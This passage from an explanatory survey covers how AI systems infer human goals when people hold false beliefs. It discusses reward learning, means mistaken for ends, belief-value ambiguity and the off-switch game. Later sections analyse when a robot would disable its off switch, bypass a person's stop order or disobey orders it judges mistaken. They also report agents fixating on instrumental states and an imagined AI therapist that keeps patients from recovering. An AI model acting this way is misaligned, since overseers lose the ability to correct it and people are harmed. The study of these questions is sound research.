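where the score of a clip is its bootstrapped return and $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$. This is the Bradley-Terry model again, except that each score includes the term $V$ for how well she expects things to go from the place where the clip ends. Her expectations don't have to be accurate. The AI fits $r$ and $V$ together, and when it makes its own plans it uses only $r$.

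In the row of squares, the AI can now explain why she chose clip A by giving the first square a high $V$. She likes ending there because she expects the treasure to be one step away, and the AI doesn't have to assume she enjoys walls. The AI can use the data to tell the two explanations apart because $r$ counts at every step of a clip, while $V$ counts only at the end. If two clips end on the same square, $V$ cancels out and her choice depends on the rewards alone.

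This is a form of belief modelling, but the AI has less to learn than with the methods in earlier sections. It only has to learn how promising each square looks to her, not how she thinks the grid works.

Marklund and Van Roy prove that the method recovers her goals under two assumptions. The first is that some reward function captures her preferences between complete futures. The second is that she prefers one clip to another exactly when she prefers the future she imagines following it. She may be wrong about that future, but she must imagine every future by the same rules and must expect the effects of any one clip to fade in the long run. Given both assumptions, some pair $(r, V)$ reproduces all her choices, and in every such pair, $r$ ranks complete futures as she does.

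In the pair that the proof constructs, her false beliefs affect $r$ only through one subtracted term, the average reward that she expects in the long run. This term is the same in every state, so it doesn't change which plan is best.

#### Two simulated people with the same goal

The method was tested on a grid of 25 squares with two simulated people. Both wanted the robot to go to the top right corner and stay there. Each step there earned a reward of 1, and steps anywhere else earned nothing. One person knew that the edges were walls. The other thought the grid wrapped around, and so valued all the corners highly because each seemed close to the goal. Each person compared pairs of short clips in which the robot moved at random.

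The AI learned the same reward function from both people, even though they made different choices. It needed about 15,000 comparisons, or 600 for every square, to bring its typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers had made the task harder by removing all the pairs of clips that ended on the same square.

A further test multiplied one person's expectations about the future by 2, 4 and 8. The larger the expectations, the more slowly the AI learned, because they outweighed the rewards in the clips. Making all the clips end on the same square sped up learning, most of all when the expectations were largest.

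Both simulated people chose exactly as the method assumes, so the experiment shows that the method works when the assumption is true. Marklund and Van Roy also consider people who choose in other ways. If people choose by partial return, the method still works, because the AI can set $V$ to zero everywhere. But if they choose by cumulative advantage and have false beliefs, this method and the other two all fail. In that case $V$ doesn't help explain their choices, and the AI again concludes that the person likes the wall. The protection therefore depends on how real people compare clips, which an experiment with simulated people can't show.

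The method also needs clips that show outcomes. A clip of the woman eating noodles shows her getting what she wants, so she can prefer it whatever she believes about the shops. A clip of her walking to the corner shows only an action. Marklund and Van Roy point out that inferring goals from actions is therefore harder and may require stronger assumptions. Their theory also assumes that the person can see everything relevant in a clip, so it doesn't help with a hidden error message or a robot hand that only seems to grasp a ball.

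### Means mistaken for ends

An AI can mistake a person's beliefs for goals even when the beliefs are true. Someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream may dislike vegetables but eat them for her health. An assistant that concludes she enjoys them will cook more vegetables instead of looking for a healthier ice cream.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show that even a slight confusion of this kind can be disastrous. They describe an agent that spends most of its time in an ordinary state worth 0. On each step it has a small chance $\epsilon$ of reaching an intermediate state worth −1. It can stay there indefinitely or move on to a goal worth $M$, after which it returns to the ordinary state.

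Suppose $\epsilon$ is 1 in 100 and $M$ is 20. An agent that always moves on to the goal averages about 0.19 per step. One that stays in the intermediate state earns −1 per step, the worst possible result. Now suppose the agent has learned a slightly wrong reward function, which gives the intermediate state a reward of 1 because it leads to the goal. Under that function, staying there earns 1 per step and moving on earns about 0.21, so the agent stays there forever.

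Marklund and colleagues prove that in this example any fixed degree of confusion, however small, leads to the worst result once $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ small enough. To find out whether standard RLHF would produce such a confusion, they assume that people choose by bootstrapped return with entirely accurate expectations, while the AI learns as if they chose by partial return. If people compare single steps from the same starting point, and the comparisons link all the states, the AI learns $V$ instead of $r$. With the numbers above, it would value the ordinary state at 0, the intermediate state at 18.6 and the goal at 19.8. It would again stay in the intermediate state.

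Standard RLHF makes a different error from assuming the person is right, since it ignores her expectations altogether. But the result is similar, because the AI learns to pursue something she valued only for what she thought it would lead to.

Something like this happened in video games when Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on rewards learned from human feedback, as Marklund and colleagues discuss. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player must climb a ladder on the way to a key, and the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. In Private Eye, the agent walked back and forth under the window where a suspect was hiding. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist that learned from comparisons between professional sessions. It might keep giving a patient the same easy exercise, because a cured patient would leave and earn it no more reward.

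The theorem covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect the problem to be common where the goal is hard to revisit and a step towards it is easy to repeat, but leave the proof for later work. They also admit that their definition of the confusion is probably too strict to fit a real learned reward function exactly. Van Roy (2025) calls the problem a continuing concern in his December lecture notes, *Reward Learning*. He suggests that an AI should keep learning about the reward while it acts, so that it can ask before doing something risky.

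### How much damage a slightly wrong model can do

The mistakes discussed so far have been large and specific. But any AI's model of a person will be at least slightly wrong, so it matters whether slight errors have only slight effects. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022), Hong, Bhatia and Dragan find that this depends on the circumstances.

They show that someone can construct a tiny bias in a person's behaviour that makes the AI's error about her reward function as large as they like. A simple calculation shows one way small errors can grow. Suppose an AI infers how much more she likes one shop than another from how often she chooses it, with $\alpha$ set to 1. If she chooses it 99.9% of the time, the AI infers a gap of 6.9. At 99.99% it infers 9.2, and as the figure approaches 100% the gap grows without limit. When she almost always chooses the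 same shop, a difference in behaviour too small to notice can therefore change the inferred gap a lot, whereas when her choices are close to evenly split, an extra percentage point changes it by only 0.04.

In that calculation, the large error is harmless when the AI is choosing between the same two shops, because it still knows which one she prefers. It becomes harmful when the AI has to weigh that preference against something else, such as a long detour to the better shop.

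Under certain conditions, the error in the reward an AI infers is at most proportional to the error in its human model, so halving the error in the model halves the guaranteed maximum error in the reward. One condition is that the reward function is identifiable. Another is log-concavity, which roughly means that the AI's fit to the data has one peak and gets worse in every direction away from it. A corollary applies the result to people with false beliefs about what actions do.

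This result doesn't justify assuming the woman is right in the noodle story. One walk to the corner isn't enough to identify her reward function, and she is more than slightly wrong about the corner shop, since she expects noodles and would get curry. The result better supports modelling her beliefs, because it suggests that an AI with a roughly accurate estimate of them can be roughly right about her goals. Hong and colleagues tested their theory with simulated biases and with data from 10 people.

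In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate reach the more pessimistic conclusion that even mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward function. A wrong world model could cause such errors. If the AI is certain that the walk to the corner leads to curry, the walk is evidence only about how much she likes curry. The AI could then assign noodles a value of 100 or −100 and explain the walk equally well.

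#### Getting the type of mistake right

An AI may not need to know exactly how wrong a person is. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with many different biases and tested how well an AI could infer their goals. Two of the biases are false beliefs about what actions do. Optimists think that good outcomes are more likely than they really are. People with an illusion of control think that their actions are more reliable than they are, according to the formula

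$$P^n(s' \mid s,a) \propto P(s' \mid s,a)^n$$

If a move succeeds 80% of the time and fails in each of two ways 10% of the time, someone with $n=2$ thinks it succeeds 97% of the time.

Many of the tests used 20 small random worlds, each with 10 states and 64 possible reward functions. Chan and colleagues measured errors by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the AI gives to the true reward function. In the noodle story, an AI that starts with even odds has a log loss of 0.69. If it assumes she knows the menu and then sees her walk to the corner, its probability for noodles falls to 27% and its log loss rises to 1.31, which is worse than if it had not watched her.

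Chan and colleagues found the same thing in simulations. When the AI treated a biased person as noisily rational, its inferences could be worse than its starting guesses. If it knew the type of bias, it often did much better than with the noisily rational model, even when it was wrong about how strong the bias was. In some cases the type didn't have to be exactly right either. An AI that used the wrong model of how people care too little about the future still did better than one that assumed noisy rationality.

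Biased people could reveal more about their goals than perfectly rational people, as long as the AI had the right model of them. In one small grid, a rational person steers away from a dangerous hole whichever of two rewards she prefers. An optimist takes the risk and heads for her favourite, so the AI can tell which one it is. In the random worlds, the AI learned most from optimists when it had the longest observations.

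The same thing happened in a driving simulation with four possible reward functions, where a pure guess has a log loss of 1.386. When the simulated driver planned seven steps ahead, the AI's log loss was 1.383, so it had learned almost nothing. When she planned only three steps ahead, it was 0.690. The short-sighted driver sometimes left the road to overtake, but only if she cared enough about speed.

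The woman's mistake about the menu could be similarly informative. Someone who knew that the shop sold both noodles and curry would walk there whichever she wanted. But if the AI knows that the woman expects to find only noodles, her walk there is evidence that she wants noodles.

All the people in these experiments were simulated. Chan and colleagues explain that a researcher can't look up a real person's true reward function to check the AI's answer, or choose that person's biases. They also say that an AI needs a precise model of a person's biases to learn more from her than from a rational person. As with Milli and Dragan's pedagogic robot, success in simulation may not carry over to real people. Simulated people make only the types of mistake that the researchers programmed, but a real person may make one that isn't on the AI's list.

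## Can false beliefs be told apart from unusual goals?

Modelling a person's beliefs helps only if the AI can tell whether a surprising choice comes from a mistake or a preference. In the ten-meal example, attributing a false belief to the woman helped only if the AI was right about it more than half the time. For some choices, the AI can't do better than guess by watching the person.

Suppose a ticket pays a prize if it rains tomorrow. One person gives rain a probability of 0.2 and values the prize at 10. Another gives rain a probability of 0.5 and values the prize at 4. The ticket is worth 2 to each of them, so they would pay the same price for it. An AI that watched them buy one couldn't tell who thought rain was more likely and who valued the prize more.

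The difference matters when the AI buys tickets for them. Suppose a ticket costs 3 and the AI knows that the chance of rain is 50%. Under belief modelling, the ticket is worth 5 to the first person and 2 to the second, so the AI should buy it for the first person only. Under belief adoption, it is worth 2 to both, so the AI buys it for neither and doesn't need to know which person it is dealing with.

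If the prize is worth the same to them in any weather, a ticket that awards it on a coin toss would tell the two people apart, because the first would pay 5 and the second would pay 2. But if the prize is an umbrella, which is no use to them unless it rains, the ticket is worth 0.5 × 0.2 × 10 to the first person and 0.5 × 0.5 × 4 to the second, which is 1 in both cases. To get any further, the AI has to assume that each of them values something the same in rain and sunshine.

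### Trading probability for value

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker found that this kind of trade can run through all of a person's preferences at once. Demski's *Probability is Real, and Value is Complex* explains the result geometrically. Give each event $E$ a probability $P(E)$ and an expected value $V(E)$, and let $Q(E) = P(E)\,V(E)$. If two events can't both happen, the probability that one of them does is the sum of their probabilities, and the same is true of $Q$. Since both quantities simply add up, we can mix one into the other:

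$$P'(E) = P(E) - k\,Q(E), \qquad Q'(E) = Q(E), \qquad V'(E) = \frac{V(E)}{1 - k\,V(E)}$$

As long as $kV$ is below 1 for every outcome, $V'$ goes up whenever $V$ does. The new probabilities and values therefore rank all events in the same order as the old ones. Demski draws each event as an arrow, with $P$ on the horizontal axis and $Q$ on the vertical axis, and rotates all the arrows together, which is why people call the result Jeffrey-Bolker rotation. The formula above is a simpler transformation from the same family.

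In Demski's example, a traveller has to choose between two paths without knowing which of two worlds she is in. In one world, the left path leads to a golden city and the right path to bandits. In the other, the right path leads to a nice village and the left path to a swamp. She thinks the worlds are equally likely and hasn't yet decided which way to go, so each of the four outcomes has a probability of 25%. With $k$ at one half, her preferences also fit a second description:

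| Outcome | Probability | Value | New probability | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, to the city | 25% | 1 | 12.5% | 2 |
| Right, to the bandits | 25% | −1 | 37.5% | −0.67 |
| Right, to the village | 25% | 0.5 | 18.75% | 0.67 |
| Left, to the swamp | 25% | −0.5 | 31.25% | −0.4 |

With the original numbers, going left is worth 0.25 and going right −0.25. With the new ones, they are worth about 0.29 and −0.22, so she goes left either way. But in the first description she thinks the bandits and the city are equally likely, while in the second she thinks the bandits are three times as likely. Steele and Stefánsson (2020), in *Notes to Decision Theory*, explain that preferences in this theory don't determine a single probability function. They add that any two probability functions that rank all propositions in the same order of likelihood must be identical. So rival descriptions of a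 person always disagree about which is more likely for at least one pair of propositions.

In the second description, the chance that the traveller is in the world with the city is 29% if she goes left but 67% if she goes right, as though her choice of path were evidence about where the city is. This is odd, as Demski agrees. An AI could reject such descriptions by assuming that people don't think this way, and the statistician Leonard Savage's axioms for decision theory do rule out the rotation. Demski considers that cheating, which it would be if the aim were to find out what can be proved from preferences alone, but an AI that has to buy someone's tickets can reasonably make the assumption. The trade also works only under some mathematical conditions. If outcomes could be good or bad without limit, only $k = 0$ would keep all the new probabilities positive.

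Demski sees the rotation as a reason not to separate beliefs from values, since his formula for policy alignment ranks the AI's actions the same way under every combination of beliefs and values that fits the person's preferences. The rotation is also a good reason not to expect choices alone to reveal what someone believes. It is a weaker argument for planning with the person's beliefs, because an AI that never separates beliefs from values can't use a better weather forecast on the person's behalf unless the person would trust that forecast.

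### Any goal can fit any behaviour

Jeffrey and Bolker's result is about perfectly rational people. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue that the problem gets worse when people can make mistakes. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner covers everything between wanting and doing, including false beliefs, forgetfulness and temptation. The person's behaviour, $\pi$, is what she would do in every possible situation. The paper assumes the AI already knows all of $\pi$, so further observation would not help. The AI must then find a planner and a reward function for which $p(R) = \pi$.

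The argument starts by showing that any reward function can fit a person's behavior. For any $R$, there is a planner that ignores $R$ and produces the person's policy $\pi$. The woman who walks to the corner shop might want noodles, curry or even a thunderstorm, if her way of pursuing it is strange enough. If the AI can't rule out any reward function, then whatever it does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the largest possible loss.

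The natural reply is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together. Any pair that fits has to generate her behaviour, so it can't be much simpler than the behaviour itself. Three absurd pairs get about as close to that minimum as possible:

- She has no goals, and her planner just produces $\pi$.
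- Her only goal is to do exactly what she does, and she pursues it perfectly.
- Her only goal is to avoid doing what she does, and she chooses the worst action every time.

The trick in the last of these also works on a sensible explanation. Reversing both the planner and the reward function that correctly describe her produces someone who wants the opposite of everything she wants and always acts against those wants. This person behaves exactly as she does, and the program describing them is only slightly longer. A preference for simplicity therefore can't distinguish a person's goals from their exact opposite.

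To complete their argument, Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complicated than the absurd ones. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for things. The effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's goals would have to include how much of each price was due to bias, along with similar details for hundreds of other biases. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and the same person may answer differently when the questions come in another order.

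This conjecture is the weakest part of the argument. A sensible account of someone is certainly complicated, but so is her behaviour, and the shortest program that generates it might work by way of beliefs and goals. A similar argument would also count against physics. One could "explain" everything that has ever happened with a single law that lists it all, and few physicists worry that a search for simple laws will end up there. However, the reversed explanation doesn't depend on the conjecture. It only requires a programming language that can express "reverse both" briefly, which any normal language can. (Someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation was one character long, but designing it would require knowing the answer.)

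Armstrong and Mindermann don't think the problem is hopeless. People judge each other's goals and mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must share some assumptions that they didn't get from behaviour alone, which the paper calls normative assumptions. Even modest ones rule out the worst answers. If the AI assumes that people do better than chance by their own standards, it can reject the explanation that a woman always picks what she likes least. Noisy rationality makes this assumption whenever $\alpha$ is above zero. In Shah's simulations, a neural network learned people's goals much better when it started from a model of near-perfect planning, which also suggests that such assumptions help.

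But modest assumptions aren't enough to determine whether the woman wants noodles or curry. Her behavior is sensible if she wants noodles and hasn't heard about the new menu, and also if she wants curry and has heard about it. Armstrong and Mindermann give a similar example from poker. Alice holds a full house, which beats any hand Bob could have unless he holds two particular cards. Bob has been betting very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and believe, based on the odds, that Bob probably doesn't have the cards. Or she may want to seduce him by letting him win big, and believe he has the cards because his confidence suggests it. The two goals are opposites, but each explains her call when combined with a reasonable belief about Bob's hand.

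They suggest looking at how Alice decides as well as what she does. If she works out her chances from the cards and calls when they are above 50%, she wants the money. If she works them out from Bob's manner and calls when they are below 50%, she wants Bob. Researchers would need to know which processes in her brain represent the cards and which represent Bob, and that is a hard problem in itself. Normally we would just watch how she played when she knew Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann agree, but point out that this already relies on assumptions about people.

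### Wrong accounts that predict well

An AI's predictions may not reveal that it is wrong about what someone knows. Steinhardt and Evans describe a person who walks to a café that has closed. If the AI assumes she knew the opening hours, it concludes that she wanted something else, such as a walk. That explains the trip well, but it would lead the AI to suggest another walk when she wanted a drink.

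In another of their cases, someone takes a drug that is widely known not to work. He may believe it works, he may have picked up the wrong pill, or he may like the side effects. An AI that predicts he will take the drug is right under all three explanations. But an assistant should tell him about a better drug in the first case, relabel the bottle in the second and leave him alone in the third. They also mention someone who keeps forgetting her passwords. An AI that watches her keystrokes without allowing for forgetting might infer that she enjoys resetting them.

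Steinhardt and Evans explain why an AI with a better account of a person's values may predict her behavior less accurately. Suppose someone spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve something important on day 100. An AI that assumes she enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. An AI that correctly identifies her goal could predict all 100, but if it is slightly wrong about her plan and misses two days, it scores 98. Predictive accuracy, the usual test, would then favor the AI that is wrong about her values.

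Steinhardt and Evans think it's reasonable to expect the details of her behavior to show whether she is working towards a goal or enjoys the task, since someone working towards a goal does a boring task differently from someone who enjoys it. But they don't rely on this. They point out that linguists expected language models built around the tree structure of sentences to beat models that predicted each word from the previous few, and the simpler models did better.

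They also ran a simulation in which Alice has nine days to write a paper and leaves it until the last day. One AI assumed that she was rational apart from random slips. After six days of watching her relax, it was very confident that she didn't care about the paper. When she finally wrote it, the AI put her behaviour down mostly to random slips and went back to roughly its starting guess. Another AI allowed for the possibility that she was putting things off, and never became confident that she didn't care. Alice's problem is temptation, not a false belief, but the first AI made the same error of treating a regular failing as a preference.

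People can also be unaware of an option. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, imagine a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping caught her eye. She never noticed a cheaper packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes she compared the two will infer that she likes flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts. Similarly, the woman in the noodle story hasn't heard of the noodle bar. Even if the corner shop still sold noodles, an AI that thought she knew about the bar might conclude that she disliked it.

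Freedman and colleagues simulated such mistakes in small grids where a robot learned from a person's route. In most cases the robot's plan was no worse, and the typical loss was zero. They also proved that losses and gains cancel out on average if the person would choose the same thing from her real options as from those the robot imagines, and errors in both directions are equally likely. The results were worst when only the robot knew about the best option and each had other options that the other didn't. In the extreme case, the person chose what was, by her own goals, the worst option on the robot's list, so the robot learned the opposite of what she wanted.

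### What breaks the tie

The simplest remedy is to watch the person somewhere else. Her mistake about the corner shop affects her choices only near that shop, but her tastes affect them everywhere. In the earlier calculation, an AI that saw her walk to the corner put the probability that she likes noodles at 64%. If it then sees her choose noodles three times in a part of town where she knows all the shops, this rises to 97%. Because the AI is now fairly sure she likes noodles, it also has more reason to think she walked to the curry shop by mistake, and it raises the probability that she hadn't heard about the menu from 80% to 91%.

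As with the ten meals, an AI that had assumed she knew the menu would also recover, as long as it expected her tastes to be the same across town. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument still applies to an AI that assumes nothing, because the woman who always picks what she likes least would have made the same choices in every place.

A change in what the person knows can be as useful as a change of place. Suppose a trusted forecast convinces both owners of the rain tickets that rain is 90% likely. The first would now pay 9 for a ticket and the second 3.6, whereas before the forecast the AI couldn't tell them apart. For this to work, the AI has to know that they heard the forecast and believed it, and that it changed only their beliefs. The test still works with the umbrella, which both value only in the rain, because once rain is nearly certain the prize is worth 10 to one of them and 4 to the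 other.

An AI can also use tasks with known goals to infer a person's beliefs, then use those beliefs to infer her unknown goals. Suppose the AI knows that someone values a prize at 10 and sees her pay 2 for a ticket that wins it if it rains. It can infer that she thinks the probability of rain is 0.2. If she then pays 1 for a ticket that wins an unfamiliar prize if it rains, that prize must be worth 5 to her. Reddy and colleagues used this method to deal with the scrambled controls.

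These remedies are consistent with the positive results in earlier sections. Lang and Forré's result requires feedback from enough different states of belief to remove the ambiguity in an evaluator's scores, and Marklund and Van Roy's theorem about bootstrapped returns assumes that people imagine all futures by the same rules. Neither result contradicts Armstrong and Mindermann, because both start from an assumption about how people choose.

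### People who learn while the AI watches

People often learn as they go, so what they know changes without anyone arranging it. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, used simulated people to test whether an AI can learn more from someone who is still learning how a task works than from someone who already knows.

They begin with a choice between two buttons, A and B. Usually A gives an apple and B gives a banana, but sometimes the machine swaps them. In the extreme case, it swaps them half the time. Someone who knows this has no reason to prefer either button, so we can't infer from her choices which fruit she likes. A beginner's first press is also uninformative, because she doesn't know what the buttons do. But suppose she presses A and gets an apple. If she likes apples, she is more likely to press A again, and if she likes bananas,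 she is more likely to try B. Her second press is evidence of her taste because she falsely believes that the choice of button makes a difference.

In a slightly larger test, Giles and Chan built a task with four possible reward functions. An experienced person would behave the same way under all four, so the AI learned nothing from 500 demonstrations by such a person. When it watched a fairly reliable learner instead, it became almost certain of the right reward function.

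The result was less one-sided in more natural settings. In a grid of 25 squares with a hole and two rewards of unknown size, the AI could learn more from learners when people made many random slips, with $\alpha$ at 2. With $\alpha$ at 10, it learned more from experienced people. In a set of small random worlds, the AI learned less from a single demonstration by a learner than from one by an expert, but more from 200 learner demonstrations than from 200 expert ones. An expert keeps showing the best route, while a learner reacts to many different outcomes, including bad ones that an expert would avoid.

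The AI gained from this only when it knew that the person was learning. The grid allowed 25 combinations of rewards, so a blind guess had a 4% chance of being right. When the AI took a learner for an expert, or an expert for a learner, it still assigned the right combination a probability of barely more than 4% after 181 demonstrations. But it did not have to know exactly how the person learned. Giles and Chan varied a setting between 0 and 1 that controls how a learner spreads credit for a reward over her earlier moves. For a learner whose true setting was 0.5, the AI assigned the right combination a probability of at least 20% whenever it assumed a setting between 0 and 0.8.

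Mistaking a learner for an expert did the most harm in the earliest demonstrations and less as she improved. Giles and Chan take this as support for the common practice of letting people try a task before researchers start recording. An assistant in daily use can't discard the early data so easily, since people often want help when a task is new to them. Giles and Chan's simulated learners followed simple formulas for updating their expectations, and the two say someone should check whether real people learn in a similar way.

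### Language models and mistaken users

Human writing is full of remarks about what people want and what they have got wrong, so an assistant built on a language model probably picks up many of the assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann say can't be learned from behaviour. It may not use them when it matters, since the coding agents that Ruan and colleagues studied usually failed to notice a flawed instruction and adapt to it.

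That is only indirect evidence about beliefs, because an agent might recognise a mistake and still do as it was told. A more direct test would be to ask the agent what the user who wanted to reinstall a Python package thinks is wrong, and then what is actually wrong. An agent that answers "the package is missing" to both questions has adopted the user's mistake, and one that answers "the wrong environment" to both has credited the user with knowledge that only the agent has.

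## Does modelling a person's mistakes weaken their power to correct the AI?

An AI that models a person's beliefs may explain away her objections as mistakes. If it does this when she tells it to stop, she could lose the ability to correct it. For example, if the woman cancels an order from the noodle bar, the AI might keep the order because it decides that she has just never heard of the place.

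*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents a small model of this problem. A robot wants what is best for the person it works for, but only she knows how much the action it is considering is worth to her. The robot can act straight away, which includes disabling its off switch or bypassing her in some other way. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can tell her what it plans to do and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off.

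If she always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the other two moves. She will let a good action through and block a bad one, which is exactly what the robot wants. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either way, even if it is very confident that the action is good. Writing $U$ for what the action is worth to her, the advantage of waiting over the next best move is

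$$\Delta = \min\big\{\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid U>0]\,P(U>0),\;\; \mathbb{E}[-U \mid U<0]\,P(U<0)\,\big\}$$

The first term is what the robot gains by waiting instead of switching itself off, and the second is the harm it avoids by waiting instead of acting.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 otherwise. Acting is worth 8 − 4 = 4 on average. Waiting is worth 8, because the person stops the action whenever it would do harm. The advantage of waiting is therefore 4.

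This works only because the robot can learn something from her decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast her with a bolt of lightning that might also switch the robot off. If lightning strikes half the time, regardless of what the action is worth, then waiting to see whether it strikes is worth 2, and the robot would do better to act.

### When she can be wrong

Now suppose that she makes the wrong decision with probability $e$, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

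$$0.8 \times 10\,(1-e) \;-\; 0.2 \times 20\,e \;=\; 8 - 12e$$

An AI that takes her errors into account stops waiting for her answer once $e$ exceeds one third, because being told to stop would no longer change its decision. If $e$ is 0.1 and she says stop, the AI's probability that the action is good falls from 80% to 31%, and it should stop. If $e$ is 0.4, the probability falls only to 73% and acting is still worth 1.8, so the AI would continue anyway and has no reason to ask.

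If the AI's numbers are right, she is better off when it bypasses her. But it may be wrong about the action. The table shows what each policy earns if the chance of a good outcome is 0.8, as the AI believes, and if it is only 0.4.

| | True chance 0.8 | True chance 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Acting without asking | 4 | −8 |
| Waiting, $e = 0$ | 8 | 4 |
| Waiting, $e = 0.1$ | 6.8 | 2.4 |
| Waiting, $e = 0.5$ | 2 | −4 |

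Even at $e = 0.5$, where her decision is no better than a coin toss, it halves the expected loss when the AI is wrong about the action. Switching itself off would be better, but an AI that believes the 0.8 figure won't do that.

An AI that assumes she is right about the world values waiting at 8 and always waits. At $e = 0.5$, waiting leaves her 2 points worse off if the AI is right about the action and 4 points better off if it is wrong. If those are the only two possibilities, bypassing her benefits her on average only when the AI is right more than two thirds of the time. The same assumption did badly over ten meals because inference depends on knowing why she made a choice, but it keeps her able to correct the AI because that only requires the AI to stop.

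The AI's estimate of her error rate also depends on its confidence in itself. Suppose it has proposed 100 actions that it thought were good, and she has rejected 40. If it is certain of its own judgement, it will put her error rate at 40% and stop asking her, even if those 40 actions were bad and she has never made a mistake.

People can look unreliable for other reasons too. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove that someone who has to choose between options she can't compare will look irrational to an AI, because she may choose differently each time. Evaluators in RLHF usually have to make such choices. An AI that learned an evaluator's error rate from these choices would overestimate it and bypass her too readily.

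### A false belief is different from a slip

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any beliefs the robot has and any pattern of human irrationality, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. Benavoli and colleagues object that it unrealistically models an irrational person as someone who picks the worse option. The example above is also unrealistic, because it treats all her mistakes as random slips.

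Suppose she might wrongly believe that actions of this kind always do harm, and would then stop all of them. The AI assigns probability $f$ to her having this belief and thinks that otherwise she always decides correctly. Waiting is worth $8(1-f)$, so the AI bypasses her once $f$ exceeds one half. If it is sure she has the belief, it already knows what she will say, so it learns nothing by asking.

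If the true chance of a good outcome is 0.4, waiting is worth $4(1-f)$, which is never negative, while acting is still worth −8. A mistaken refusal loses only the good the action would have done. If she instead mistakenly believes that these actions are always safe, the AI has no reason to go around her, because she would approve anyway. So an AI that models false beliefs has the most reason to bypass the people whose mistakes make them cautious.

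A result in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues fits this. They assume the robot's estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and show that the advantage of waiting is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\pi'(U)\big] - |\mu|\,P(C)$$

Here $\pi(U)$ is the chance that she lets an action worth $U$ go ahead, and $\pi'$ is how quickly that chance rises with $U$. $C$ is the event that she overrides the robot's best guess. The first part is large when the robot is uncertain and her decisions closely follow what the action is worth. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if her overrides were random. If she stops everything, her decisions don't depend on the action's value, so the first part is zero, and a robot that expects the action to be good expects to lose the action's whole average value by waiting.

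Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't think a robot should always defer to a person. They say it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone to show the child a big red off switch. The car's job is clear, and the child can't tell whether it is driving badly. This is a good objection to assuming everyone is right. It is easier to accept for toddlers because adults have already agreed that toddlers shouldn't control cars, whereas in the off-switch game the robot decides for itself whose judgement is good enough.

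Designers might try to keep the robot waiting for the person's decision by making it less certain than its evidence warrants. In the model, the robot is most useful to the person when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and becomes less useful as the designer exaggerates that uncertainty. The loss is greater when the robot has more actions to choose from.

### Obedience against results

A person who supervises an AI usually gives it many orders, and the AI can learn from all of them. *Should robots be obedient?*, by Milli and colleagues, compares a robot that follows every order with one that uses the orders to estimate what the person values and then does whatever is best under that estimate. In most of the analysis, the robot's choice in one round doesn't affect later rounds.

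If the person always gives the best order, the best possible robot always obeys. If she sometimes makes mistakes, the best robot does at least as well as the obedient one in every round, but it can do better only by disobeying. Once it has learned her values, it follows her orders only when they are the best ones. The more random her orders are, the more the robot can eventually gain by disobeying, but the longer it takes to learn what she wants.

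Their simulations show the same trade-off. The robot chose between ten actions, each described by ten features, and the person's values were ten random weights on those features. As the robot learned, it earned more than an obedient robot would have, and it obeyed less and less.

These results assume the robot has the right model of the person. Milli and colleagues also tested robots whose list of features was wrong. Suppose the woman cares about taste, price and packaging, but the robot's model includes only taste and price. When she orders a more expensive meal because it comes without plastic, the robot treats her choice as a mistake. In the simulations, robots with missing features obeyed less than they should have, and sometimes did worse than if they had followed every order. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than necessary but still ended up with the full advantage.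 The paper therefore recommends giving a robot too many features rather than too few.

It also recommends estimating values by maximum likelihood. A robot that does this picks the values that make the person's orders most probable and ignores what it believed about her values beforehand. When she is noisily rational, this robot obeys her first order if any robot that infers values would. It also doesn't need to know how often she slips. If it assumes twice the true amount of randomness, it doubles all its estimated weights, which leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. For the theoretically best robot, however, a wrong estimate of her reliability can change what it does.

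Even the maximum-likelihood robot refuses some orders. Suppose three actions score −1, 0 and 1 on both of two features. The middle action is never the single best one, whatever weights the person puts on the features, so if she orders it, the robot concludes that she has made a mistake. Such orders should be rare if the robot has the right features, and Milli and colleagues use this as a test. The robot obeys its first ten orders regardless, then checks how many it would have obeyed if each had been the first. If it would have obeyed nearly all of them, it starts to act on its own estimate. Otherwise, it probably lacks a feature that matters to her, and it keeps obeying. In the simulations, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and just as well when they weren't.

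The test would miss most false beliefs. It detects orders that no set of values could explain, but a simple set of values can usually explain an order based on a false belief. The woman's order from the corner shop makes sense for someone who likes curry, so the robot would pass its own test and obey her, while learning the wrong thing about her tastes.

### A sign error

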